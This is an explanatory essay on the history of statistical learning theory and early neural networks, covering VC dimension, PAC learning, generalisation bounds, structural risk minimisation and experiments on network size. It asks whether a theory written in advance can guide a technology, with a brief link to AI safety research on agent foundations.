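# Statistical learning theory and deep learning: how far a theory written beforehand guided the field, and what that implies for AI safety

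## What a theory of learning is, and what it could guide

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a machine that has learned from examples will also be right about new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid its foundations in Moscow in 1968, and in 1984 Leslie Valiant added PAC learning, a version that also counts computing time. Deep learning, the practice of training large neural networks, has produced most of the visible progress in artificial intelligence since 2012. Because the theory came decades before deep learning's success, their history is a test of how much a theory written in advance can help a technology that arrives later. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is on its way, but they concede that practitioners still train networks by methods found largely through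 trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily work.

The case matters to AI safety because some safety researchers are working on theories of safe agents before such agents exist, in research called agent foundations and deconfusion. Others doubt this approach because of what happened with learning theory. They argue that if the mathematics of learning could not guide deep learning, a mathematics of safe agents may not guide their development either.

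### Learning from labelled examples

Recognising handwritten digits is a standard teaching example. A machine that sorts post must turn a picture of a digit into one of ten answers, and nobody knows how to define a seven in terms of pixels. Engineers therefore give the machine example pictures, each with its correct answer, called a label. The best-known collection is MNIST, which Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges had assembled by 1994 from the files of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its usual form has 60,000 pictures to learn from and 10,000 to test with, according to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, or 784 numbers.

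The theory assumes that every example is an independent draw from a probability distribution over pictures and labels. The distribution can be unknown, but the training pictures and the future pictures must come from the same one. Real collections meet this assumption only roughly, and the raw NIST files clearly violated it. Yadav and Bottou (2019) recount in *Cold Case*, a reconstruction of how MNIST was made, that 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and 500 high-school students wrote the test digits, which were substantially harder. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups to fix this. Even so, Yadav and Bottou found that 4,999 of the 10,000 test pictures come from only 48 writers, and two sevens by the same writer resemble each other more than two independent draws would.

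A learning method searches a hypothesis class, the set of functions from pictures to answers that it is able to produce. One simple class contains the linear rules, which multiply each pixel by a fixed weight, add up the products for each of the ten digits and pick the digit with the highest total. Within its class the method looks for a function with a low training error, meaning a small share of mistakes on the examples it learns from. What a post office needs is a low true error, the share of mistakes over everything the source will ever produce. Hardt and Recht connect the two by an identity:

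true error = training error + (true error − training error)

They call it a tautology, but it is useful. A builder can measure the training error and reduce it, so the only unknown is the term in the bracket, the generalisation gap. A small gap does not by itself make a program useful. A program that answers "three" to every picture is wrong about nine times in ten on any sample, so its gap is close to zero, but it is useless. At the other extreme, a program that stores all 60,000 training pictures and guesses at anything else has a training error of zero and a true error near 90%.

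The program that stores its examples is an extreme case of overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of a sample at the expense of new cases. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) gives the example of a dog that sits only when it hears the exact sound its owner made in training. Textbooks long illustrated overfitting with a U-shaped curve. As the hypothesis class grows richer, the training error keeps falling, while the true error falls to a minimum and then rises. Capacity control, the advice to keep a model small relative to the number of examples, follows from that picture. Hardt and Recht reproduce the curve but say it bears little resemblance to what practitioners observe.

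The practical safeguard is to hold some examples back and measure the error on those. Researchers commonly take this test error minus the training error as the generalisation gap. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) objects that the test error only estimates the true error, and that treating the two as one can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same data and changes in the data's source. MNIST offers a way to measure how much this matters, because its makers prepared 60,000 test pictures but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing 50,000, which no researcher could have tuned a model against, and tried a network of a 1990s design on both sets. It misread 0.82% of the official test pictures and 1.08% of the unused ones, a difference just about within the margins of error. Across the methods they tried, the model that did better on the official set generally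 did better on the unused one too.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. A small one for digits feeds the 784 pixel values to a layer of 300 units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. Ten output units then combine the 300 results into ten scores, and the highest score is the answer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, 238,510 of them in this example; a deep network stacks many more layers. Training starts from random parameters and improves them by gradient descent, which repeats the step

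θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss on the training examples, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The loss is a smooth stand-in for the training error. A count of mistakes changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, and Hardt and Recht note that minimising the count directly is computationally intractable even for linear rules.

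Simon and colleagues point out that the builder of a network specifies its architecture, data, objective and update rule, and that an experimenter can record every weight at every training step. They see the complex interactions between these parts as the obstacle to a theory.

Even the small network above has about four times as many parameters as MNIST has training pictures, which makes it overparameterised. Hardt and Recht reprint a table of results from LeCun's website as of February 1999. A linear rule misclassified 12.0% of the test digits. A network with one layer of 300 hidden units misclassified 4.7%, and one with 1,000 hidden units, and so about 795,000 parameters, misclassified 4.5%. LeNet-5, whose layers use the layout of an image, reached 0.95%. The difference between 4.7% and 4.5% is within the noise of a 10,000-picture test, but a builder who trusted capacity control would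 have expected the larger network to do worse.

### Bounds, and when they are vacuous

A bound is a formula that turns what a builder can observe into a ceiling on future error. *The State of Tight Bounds*, a post by the machine-learning researcher John Langford on his blog, likens bounds to the confidence intervals of classical statistics. The simplest bound concerns a single function that somebody fixed before looking at the examples. Its mistakes on n independent examples behave like tosses of a biased coin, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of heads can stray from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

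true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 10,000 test pictures and δ = 5%, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. It is this large because it has to hold for every possible source of data. Yadav and Bottou use the ordinary approximate interval, which takes into account that an error rate near 1% varies little from sample to sample, and get a margin of 0.2 points.

The formula does not hold if a builder puts the training error into it. The program that stores its 60,000 examples has a training error of zero, so the formula would guarantee a true error of at most half a percent, but the true error is near 90%. The formula fails because the method chose its function after seeing the examples. When many candidates are scored on the same sample, the best score is often partly due to luck. A guarantee based on the training error therefore has to allow for every function the method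 might have picked, which adds a term that grows with the capacity of the hypothesis class. The VC dimension is one measure of that capacity.

With a rich enough class, the added term becomes so large that the bound is vacuous. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misread fewer than 500% of new MNIST digits. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) uses a stricter standard, counting a bound as vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. For ten equally common digits, that means any error ceiling of 90% or more. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, explain that the VC dimension of a network is typically at least the number of its parameters, so a bound based on it needs about as many examples as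 parameters before the ceiling drops below 100%. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures and the small network above has 238,510 parameters, so the resulting bound is a correct theorem that rules nothing out.

### Five services a theory can render

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote that he had spent forty years in "a field plagued with theory" before he turned to machine learning. In *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, Breiman (1995) defined theory as a mathematical framework plus theorems plus proofs. He thought it could provide comfort (by proving that a working method works), give insight into why the method works, and suggest new methods, among other uses. Langford gives a shorter list in *The State of Tight Bounds*: bounds can help people judge a trained predictor, understand what learning is, and design algorithms. When asking how theory could guide a whole technology, it helps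 to separate five things it might provide: design advice, predictions of performance, warnings of failures, explanations after the fact, and vocabulary.

Design advice concerns what to build. In another post, *Use of Learning Theory*, Langford recommends a class of rules with more capacity when a problem has few features and many examples, and linear rules when it has many features and little data. He finds the theory most useful in its crudest forms, because worst-case bounds tend to be loose in practice. Advice can also do harm. In an online reply, *Yann Response*, LeCun claims that a preference for methods with provable guarantees led the field to abandon neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. LeCun had championed neural networks, so his account needs checking against the record of those years.

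A prediction of performance is a numerical estimate, made in advance, of how well a system will do. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a classical example in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*. In many statistical settings, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so if n examples bring 90% accuracy, it takes roughly 3n more to reach 95%. A vacuous bound, by definition, can't provide such an estimate. Langford concludes in *The State of Tight Bounds* that bounds computed from held-out test data are the best tool for judging a predictor, and that those computed from training data are not very effective. But a test-set bound can be computed only once the system exists.

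Builders can use warnings to predict where a system will fail. Some warnings follow from a theory's assumptions. For example, a guarantee for digits written by Census employees does not extend to digits written by students, because the source has changed. Other warnings turn out to be false. Barak recalls that Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued in 1992 that the neural networks of the day were largely inadequate for difficult problems of perception, and that designers would have to build important properties in by hand. They based this on the trade-off behind the U-shaped curve. Barak thinks they were completely wrong, though he grants that this is easy to say in hindsight. A theory therefore deserves credit for a warning only if the failure occurs, and a false warning does harm if people act on it.

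Explanation comes after the technology. Simon and colleagues cite the steam engine, which engineers built before anyone had a theory of heat engines and which then helped motivate thermodynamics. Aerodynamics likewise followed the first aircraft, then made better aircraft possible. An explanation developed after the first machines can still guide the design of later ones.

Vocabulary here means the concepts builders use to frame their questions. Engineers who have never proved a theorem still talk about overfitting and model capacity. In *Use of Learning Theory*, Langford stresses that theory also helps builders recognise what type of learning problem they have, or whether it is a learning problem at all. Vocabulary matters to regulators too. Simon and colleagues argue that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe.

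A theory can do one of these things well and fail at another. Barak uses an example from astronomy to distinguish prediction from explanation. Ptolemy's earth-centred model, which had many adjustable parts, predicted the planets' positions better than Copernicus's first model, but Copernicus's was the better starting point for an explanation. A theory can also be useful for prediction but not for design, or the reverse, though the evidence for this is harder to interpret. A reader of *The State of Tight Bounds* illustrated the difficulty with a mock bound, in which the probability of error for any model with a parameter θ is at most 1 + θ². The bound is always true, but minimising it sets θ to zero, which is worthless advice. The same reader argued that demanding tight bounds would have ruled out many loose ones that helped people design algorithms.

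Langford replied that the bounds he had in mind never exceed 1, but he admitted that the field did not fully understand which bounds are sensible to minimise. Another reader passed on a complaint from the researcher Matthias Seeger that, as a builder varies a method's setting, the bound's curve can have a different shape from the true error's, and the setting that minimises the bound is then the wrong one. Whether a bound gives good design advice depends on whether builders who followed the advice got better machines than builders who ignored it, and neither the bound's truth nor its tightness settles that.

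## 1968–1989: When can learning from examples be guaranteed?

Vapnik and Chervonenkis came to the theory through their own learning method, the Generalized Portrait, which they developed as doctoral students in Moscow between 1962 and 1964. The method separates two kinds of pattern with a hyperplane (in two dimensions, a straight line). According to *Measures of Complexity* (Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, 2015), they then faced the question of why a rule that makes no mistakes on the training examples should be expected to make few on new ones. Their first answer built on an idea from Mikhail Bongard, a Moscow pattern-recognition researcher, that learning is the choice of one rule from a set of possible rules. If that set is finite, a short calculation gives a guarantee.

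### Finite classes

In its modern form, the calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality for a single function, here in its two-sided version:

P( |true error − observed error| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Now let the method choose from a hypothesis class H with |H| members. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. The chance that the sample misleads by more than ε about any function in the class is therefore at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ, and solving for n, gives

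n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

For a million functions and ε = δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5 and the formula gives 3,501 examples. With that many, there is a 95% probability that all million functions have training errors within five percentage points of their true errors. This property is called uniform convergence. It removes the problem of luck in the choice of function, because the guarantee covers whichever function the method picks. The number of examples required grows slowly with the size of the class. A trillion functions would need only 6,264, whereas halving ε would quadruple the requirement.

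The 1964 result of Vapnik, Chervonenkis and their colleague L. M. Dronfort concerned rules that make no training mistakes. A function with a true error above ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) proves a version in which ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough, or 337 for the same million functions. Other researchers objected that the 1964 result covered only the very special case of a finite list of rules and a perfect fit. According to Vovk and colleagues, this criticism led Vapnik and Chervonenkis to study infinite classes.

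### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Even the straight lines in a plane form an infinite class, for which the formula above requires infinitely many examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, avoided this problem by counting labellings instead of functions. Two lines with the same sample points on each side make identical predictions on the sample, so they count once. The growth function G(n) is the largest number of different labellings that a class can give to n points. For rules of the form "yes if x is at most a", Vapnik and Chervonenkis found that G(n) is only n + 1, although a can take infinitely many values.

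A class shatters a set of n points if it can label them in all 2ⁿ possible ways. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For lines in the plane it is 3. If three points form a triangle, a line can separate any one of them from the other two or leave all three on one side, and either side can take either label, which gives all eight labellings. Three points in a row fail because no line can separate the middle one from the other two, but the definition requires only one set that works. Every set of four points fails. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the four form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If three or more are in a row, they fail for the same reason as before. In a space with k dimensions the VC dimension is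 k + 1, so a linear rule that separates one digit from the rest using 784 pixel values has a VC dimension of 785.

The VC dimension is useful because of a combinatorial fact that most textbooks call the Sauer lemma. If a class has VC dimension d, then

G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to pick i points out of n. The right-hand side grows like n to the power d. A class therefore either produces all 2ⁿ labellings for every n, or it falls back to polynomial growth as soon as n exceeds d, with no case in between. For 100 points and d = 3 the lemma allows 166,751 labellings, out of roughly 10³⁰ conceivable ones, and lines in the plane achieve just 9,902. Bottou (2011), in *About the origins of the VC lemma*, traces its history. Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced the result without proof in 1968 and proved a slightly weaker bound in 1971. Norbert Sauer published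 the sharper one in 1972, to answer a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and learning played no part in his motivation.

With the growth function in place of |H|, Vapnik and Chervonenkis obtained their uniform convergence theorem. For n ≥ 2/ε²,

P( some function in H has |true error − training error| > ε ) ≤ 4 G(2n) e^(−ε²n/8)

The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine a second sample of n examples from the same source. If some function's training error is far from its true error, then with probability at least one half its errors on the two samples also differ noticeably. The unknown true error thus drops out, at the price of a factor of 2.
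2. Only 2n points are now involved, and on these the class can behave in at most G(2n) different ways. The infinite class has become a finite one.
3. Shuffle the 2n examples between the two samples at random. For any one labelling, a large difference between the halves is then unlikely, with probability at most 2e^(−ε²n/8). The union bound over all G(2n) labellings completes the argument.

An exponential shrinks faster than any polynomial grows, so a finite VC dimension is sufficient for uniform convergence. Vapnik and Chervonenkis wrote that in many applications it is important to know how large the sample must be. For lines in the plane, with ε = δ = 0.05, their inequality requires about 91,600 examples. Anyone fitting a line with three adjustable numbers would expect to need far fewer, and part of the excess comes from loose steps in the proof.

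Vapnik and Chervonenkis intended the theorem for people building learning algorithms. Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that the three-page limit of their 1968 note left room only for essentials, and that they still included the remark that such a law is "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". In his view, their larger achievement was to split the analysis of learning into three questions: how well the functions in the class can approximate the truth, how reliably a sample identifies a good one, and how a computer can find it.

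### Valiant and the cost of computing

The uniform convergence theorem does not help with the last of those questions, because it applies to whatever function the method returns, however long the search takes. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, made computing time part of the definition of learning. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), he took as his model the theory of computability, which had helped to explain human calculation, suggested how to build computers and shown what no computer can do. He hoped a theory of learning would bring the same three benefits.

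In today's notation, a class is PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct", a name that Valiant's paper does not use) if one algorithm meets the following conditions for every function in the class, every source of examples, and every choice of ε and δ:

- with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a function whose true error is at most ε;
- its running time, and so the number of examples it reads, grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

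Valiant's own version was narrower. He used a single parameter for both ε and δ, and his learned programs could wrongly output "no" but never wrongly output "yes". He showed that some classes of rules are learnable in this sense. In one of them, a rule is a set of conditions that must all hold, and each condition requires at least one of up to k simple facts to be true, as in "it is grey or it has tusks". The learner starts with every possible condition and removes each one that a genuine example violates. Valiant imagined a robot supplying such examples by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears, to pass on its concept of an elephant to other robots. With t simple facts there are fewer than (2t)^(k+1) possible conditions, so the work stays manageable for a fixed k.

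He used cryptography to argue that some functions are easy to compute but cannot be learned in practice. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key, and the label of a message is the first bit of its encrypted form. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys and so at most that many functions. By the finite-class formula for perfect fits, about 1,835 labelled messages therefore contain enough information to predict further labels with 95% accuracy. A learner with unlimited time could find a key that fits them by trying every one. If the cipher is secure, however, no feasible computation will find such a key, or even a good approximation to the function.

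Valiant concluded that if the learnable classes are as limited as his results suggested, a machine can learn complicated concepts only in stages, and a teacher has to identify, name and order the intermediate concepts much as a programmer would. Deep networks later learned their intermediate steps without such a teacher. This is consistent with his theorems, which concern methods that must succeed on every function in a class, but it is evidence against using them to predict which of the functions people cared about they could build systems to learn.

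### What "distribution-free" means

Valiant's definition and the 1971 theorem both require the guarantee to hold for every possible source of examples. Blumer and colleagues show how this can work with an example. Suppose a man has a "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. On a chart of weight against height, "medium build" is a rectangle, which the learner has to find from a sample of men labelled "medium" or "not medium". A simple method is to draw the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the men labelled "medium".

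This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so it makes mistakes only in the margin between them. We can mark a strip along each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to contain a share ε/4 of the population. If the sample includes at least one man from each strip, the margin contains at most a share ε. The chance that at least one strip contains none of the n men sampled is at most 4(1 − ε/4)ⁿ, which falls below δ once n reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ), or 351 men for ε = δ = 0.05. This holds however heights and weights are distributed, so 351 men would also be enough in a population of jockeys, although the strips would lie elsewhere.

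The guarantee still covers only average error on inputs from a single source, so a learned program may be wrong about every input that the source almost never produces. Valiant accepted this, writing that the behaviour of teacher and learner on "unnatural inputs is irrelevant".

For this kind of guarantee, Blumer and colleagues settled which classes qualify. Leaving computing time aside, and apart from trivial classes and a technical condition, a class is learnable from a number of examples that does not depend on the source if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. Any method that returns a function from the class with no training mistakes succeeds once n reaches the larger of

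(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)

and no method of any kind can succeed if n is below the larger of

((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) and d(1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ))

Both bounds grow in proportion to d, but they are far apart. With ε = δ = 0.05, the upper bound for lines in the plane is 3,851 examples and the lower bound is 57. For a linear rule on 784 pixels, the upper bound is about a million and the lower bound is 632, and the 60,000 training pictures of MNIST lie between the two. The theory was right that the worst case depends on d, but someone building the 784-pixel classifier would still have been unsure, by a factor of more than a thousand, how much data to collect.

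The proof of the lower bound uses a worst-case source. It produces only d points that the class can shatter, all equally often, and any labelling of them may be the right one. The labels a learner has seen then give no information about the rest, and any guess for an unseen point is wrong for half of the functions that remain possible. Natural data may be much easier to learn from, so a guarantee that covers every source may require more examples than necessary. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already proved a second theorem that takes the source into account. It replaces the largest possible number of labellings with the number that typically occurs on samples from that source. Uniform convergence holds exactly when the expected logarithm of this number, divided by the sample size n, tends to zero as n grows. But a builder who doesn't know the source cannot check this condition in advance.

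### Structural risk minimisation

Practical learning also does not require a finite VC dimension. Blumer and colleagues give the example of rules that label a point "yes" if it falls in any of a finite number of separate intervals. This class has an infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size is enough for every rule in it, yet they call one method for learning such rules very practical. It works because the number of examples it needs grows with the number of intervals in the true rule. A learner can therefore use a very rich class if it keeps the complexity of the function it chooses in proportion to the data.

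Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned this idea into a procedure in the 1970s. An early treatment is Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1975), in *Asymptotic properties of the method of ordered minimization*, and the procedure later became known as structural risk minimisation. The builder arranges functions in a series of classes, each containing the one before, with growing VC dimensions. Within each class the method finds the function with the lowest training error. It then adds a capacity term and keeps the function for which the sum, a ceiling on the true error, is lowest. Solving the 1971 inequality for ε, with the Sauer lemma in place of G(2n), gives one such term:

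√( 8( d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ) / n )

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The table applies it with δ = 0.05 to three nested classes with made-up training errors, which for simplicity stay the same as the sample grows. (Strictly, the three classes should share the 5% between them, which changes the figures only slightly.)

| VC dimension | Training error | Ceiling with 100,000 examples | Ceiling with 1,000,000 examples |
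|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 17.7% | 14.0% |
| 30 | 6% | 21.5% | 11.4% |
| 300 | 5% | 47.5% | 20.4% |

With 100,000 examples, the procedure picks the simplest class, even though its training error is twice that of the next one. With a million, it picks the middle class. This is an exact form of capacity control. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, 1991) defines the method as tuning a classifier's capacity to the available amount of training data. Vapnik thought the field needed a rule of this kind more than it needed further algorithms, and wrote in 1991 that researchers had many algorithms but still lacked a clear understanding of the general principle on which to base the search for solutions.

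The procedure uses these loose ceilings only to compare classes. In their character-recognition experiments, Guyon and colleagues report that the setting with the lowest guaranteed error was very close to the one with the lowest test error. They also write that the theory can provide only a few guidelines for deciding which functions belong in the small classes and which only in the large ones. The builder has to make that decision, and a good arrangement reflects what the builder already knows about the problem.

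## 1988–2000: Applying the guarantees to neural networks

By the late 1980s, researchers had trained neural networks to pronounce English text, predict parts of protein structure and play backgammon. They used backpropagation, which calculates the slope of the loss for every weight by working backwards from the output layer, so that gradient descent can train hidden layers too. They still chose the size of a network by educated guess. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) tried to replace the guess with a calculation from VC theory.

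### Examples per weight

Baum and Haussler studied networks of threshold units, which output +1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. A single unit is a linear rule, so its VC dimension equals the number of its weights, counting the threshold as a weight. The units' labels for n examples determine the network's labels, so the number of ways the network can label the examples is at most the product of its units' growth functions. For N units with W weights in total, that product is at most (eNn/W)^W, so the network's VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(eN).

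From this they derived a sample size, using a version of the uniform convergence theorem that is sharper for small errors. Suppose a network classifies at least a share 1 − ε/2 of its n training examples correctly, and

n ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

Then, with probability at least 1 − 8e^(−1.5W), its true error is at most ε. This holds for every source of examples and every training method. Baum and Haussler also proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed by fully connected networks with one hidden layer. If the number of examples falls below a certain multiple of W/ε, every learning method has at least a 1% chance of ending with an error above ε on some sources, even though some choice of weights would make no errors on them.

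Taken literally, the formula is of no use for building a network. A network that decides whether a digit is a seven, with 784 inputs, 300 hidden units and one output, has 235,801 weights. For an error of 10%, the formula requires about 866 million examples. Baum and Haussler wrote that the constant 32 was certainly too high and that the right values were probably closer to 1. Dropping the constant and the logarithm leaves a rule of thumb, n ≈ W/ε, or ten examples per weight for an error of 10%. The engineer Bernard Widrow had suggested the same rule in 1987, and Baum and Haussler thought it worked fairly well in practice.

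The rule can be checked against the later MNIST dataset. For 60,000 training images and a target error of 5%, it allows 3,000 weights, enough for a fully connected network with three hidden units. The network with 300 hidden units in LeCun's table had about 80 times as many weights as the rule allows, and it misclassified 4.7% of the test digits.

### Capacity control in network design

LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories cut the number of free parameters in its digit readers by weight sharing, in which one parameter controls many connections. Each unit in the first layer sees only a small patch of the picture, and units that see different patches use the same weights, so together they search the whole picture for one feature, such as a short stroke. LeCun and colleagues (1989) justified this in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* from their knowledge of images,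 reasoning that a feature can appear in many places and so is worth looking for everywhere. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, 1989), stated the general principle of minimising the number of free parameters without reducing the network's computational power too much.

Even with weight sharing, the zip-code network had nearly 10,000 free parameters. In *Deep Neural Nets*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls it the earliest real-world application he knows of for a network trained end to end with backpropagation. He reports that it was trained on 7,291 pictures. The rule of thumb would have required almost 100,000 for an error of 10%. A later version came closer to the rule, with about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 free parameters. The group trained it on some 9,300 examples, or 3.6 per parameter.

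This smaller network was the test case for a pruning method. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (LeCun then wrote his name as two words), wanted to delete the parameters that mattered least to the loss. At the end of training the loss is near a minimum, so its slope is close to zero, and setting a parameter u to zero raises the loss by about

hu²/2

where h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of u. A large weight can go if the loss is flat in its direction, while a small one may have to stay. The builder trains the network, deletes the parameters with the lowest values of hu²/2, retrains, and repeats. Le Cun and colleagues removed about 1,500 parameters, 60% of the total, with almost no change in the loss on either training or test examples.

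"Optimal Brain Damage" gave a theoretical reason for pruning, citing Baum and Haussler among others for the claim that networks with too many weights do not generalise well. But deleting 60% of the weights hardly changed the test results, which should have improved clearly if the surplus weights had been doing much harm. The definite gain was in speed, with a slight improvement in accuracy. Better support for pruning came from a refined method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, which produced a 1,560-weight network for pronouncing English text that generalised better than the original 18,000-weight network, NETtalk. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues also reported that this method lowered the test error further than early stopping did on its own. Early stopping, which was already common practice, means ending training when the error on a held-out validation set reaches its minimum.

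Weight decay leaves all the weights in place but keeps them small. The builder adds a penalty to the loss and minimises

loss + γ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Guyon and colleagues showed that this is a form of structural risk minimisation. The nested classes are the sets of rules whose ‖w‖² stays below a series of rising limits, and each limit corresponds to a value of γ. For linear rules they measured the resulting capacity as

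h′ = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ)

where λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along the i-th of its principal directions. A direction with a curvature far above γ counts as almost one full parameter, and a direction with a curvature far below γ counts as almost nothing.

They tried this on 600 training digits and 600 test digits, first with linear rules on the pixels and then with rules that also use the products of pixel pairs. They also blurred the pictures to different degrees before training. The table gives the test errors.

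| | Pixels only | With products of pixel pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no weight decay | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| Best weight decay | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| Best weight decay and blurring | 4.3% | 0.8% |

The rules with pixel pairs had 66,049 weights, about 110 for each training example, but with the best settings their capacity by the formula was just 196. Guyon and colleagues concluded that capacities computed from the architecture alone are "overly pessimistic". Vapnik, a founder of the theory, was one of them, so he had given up counting weights as early as 1991. The resulting guarantee was weaker, because h′ depends on the training pictures, whereas the 1971 theorem needs a class that the builder fixed before seeing them. Guyon and colleagues also had to rescale the guaranteed error to fit it on the same graph as the measured one, so it could not be used to predict the error.

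### Bias and variance

Statisticians had another argument for small networks. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, treated a network as a statistical estimator, whose answer depends on the sample it happened to learn from. Imagine many builders who train the same design on separate samples from one source. Let f(x) be one builder's answer for the input x, f̄(x) the average of all their answers, and t(x) the best possible answer. Then

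average of (f(x) − t(x))² = (f̄(x) − t(x))² + average of (f(x) − f̄(x))²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging the network's answers over all the samples. The second is the variance, or how much those answers differ from sample to sample. A network with one hidden unit will give nearly the same poor answer whichever sample it is trained on, so its bias is high and its variance low. If a network can fit every chance detail of its sample, its bias is low, but its answers may vary widely.

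The equation is an identity and holds for any learning method. Concluding from it that variance must rise with the number of weights requires a further assumption about how training uses the extra weights. Training can also add variance that has little to do with capacity, because runs from different starting points end in different solutions. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, point out that averaging several networks reduces this part of the variance.

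Geman and colleagues argued, from their analysis and from experiments with handwritten numerals, that the fundamental challenge was how to represent a problem rather than learning as such. This was reasonable advice in 1992, and weight sharing is a good example because it builds knowledge about images into the network. But the argument was a weaker basis for their forecast about what neural networks could not do.

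### Experiments against the bounds

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro measured how fast the error falls as the training set grows. The bounds on the error are roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples, so doubling the examples roughly halves the bound. In one task the network received 50 binary inputs and had to decide whether more than half of them were 1. In another it received 50 real numbers between 0 and 1 and had to decide whether their sum exceeded 25. A network without hidden units can solve both tasks and has the same VC dimension in each. Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 networks at each of many sample sizes between 40 and 500, and tested every network on 2,048 new examples.

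In *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1992) found that the error on the binary task fell exponentially, far faster than the bounds suggest. On the real-valued task it fell like 1/n and stayed within a small constant factor of one published bound. A second pair of tasks, which required hidden units, showed a similar difference, although the evidence for the exponential curve was less conclusive. All the measured errors lay below the bounds. Cohn and Tesauro nevertheless concluded that worst-case bounds might be more relevant to average performance than people had realised. Their results show that two problems with the same VC dimension can differ greatly in difficulty. Theories from statistical physics had predicted both kinds of curve, but Cohn and Tesauro found no evidence for the mechanism those theories proposed.

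While these experiments varied the amount of data, Lawrence and colleagues also varied the size of the network. They generated data with a random network of 20 inputs and 10 hidden units, so 10 hidden units were enough for a perfect fit, and then trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units. They used neither weight decay nor early stopping, and repeated each run ten times. Networks with 40 hidden units had the lowest average test error with both 2,000 and 20,000 training examples. With 200 examples, fewer than the 221 parameters of the smallest network, networks with 30 hidden units did best, although every size did poorly.

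They also trained networks to recognise ten people from five photographs of each. The networks had between 7,810 and 18,210 weights but only 50 training photographs, and the largest had the lowest test error. Training all of them for twice as long made no significant difference.

Lawrence and colleagues attributed the larger networks' advantage to the search for good weights. None of the networks trained on the artificial data reached the perfect fit that was possible, but the larger ones usually came closer. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had treated the reliability of a sample and the computer's search as separate questions, and here a larger class of functions made the search easier. Lawrence and colleagues expected the advantage to disappear if the small networks could be trained perfectly. They still considered solutions with few parameters desirable and did not recommend large networks in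 general. They also cited Müller and colleagues, who had found strong overfitting in networks of up to 256 weights when examples were scarce.

*Overfitting in Neural Nets*, by Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, reported the broadest test in 2000. It covered seven problems, including steering a car from camera images and pronouncing English text. They kept the training sets small, at 100 to 1,000 examples, so that overfitting was possible, and varied the networks from 2 to 800 hidden units, or from about 500 to 100,000 parameters. With early stopping, the oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so slight that it took many runs to confirm. Networks that were a little too small usually performed worse than networks that were far too large. Small networks could also overfit if trained for too long.

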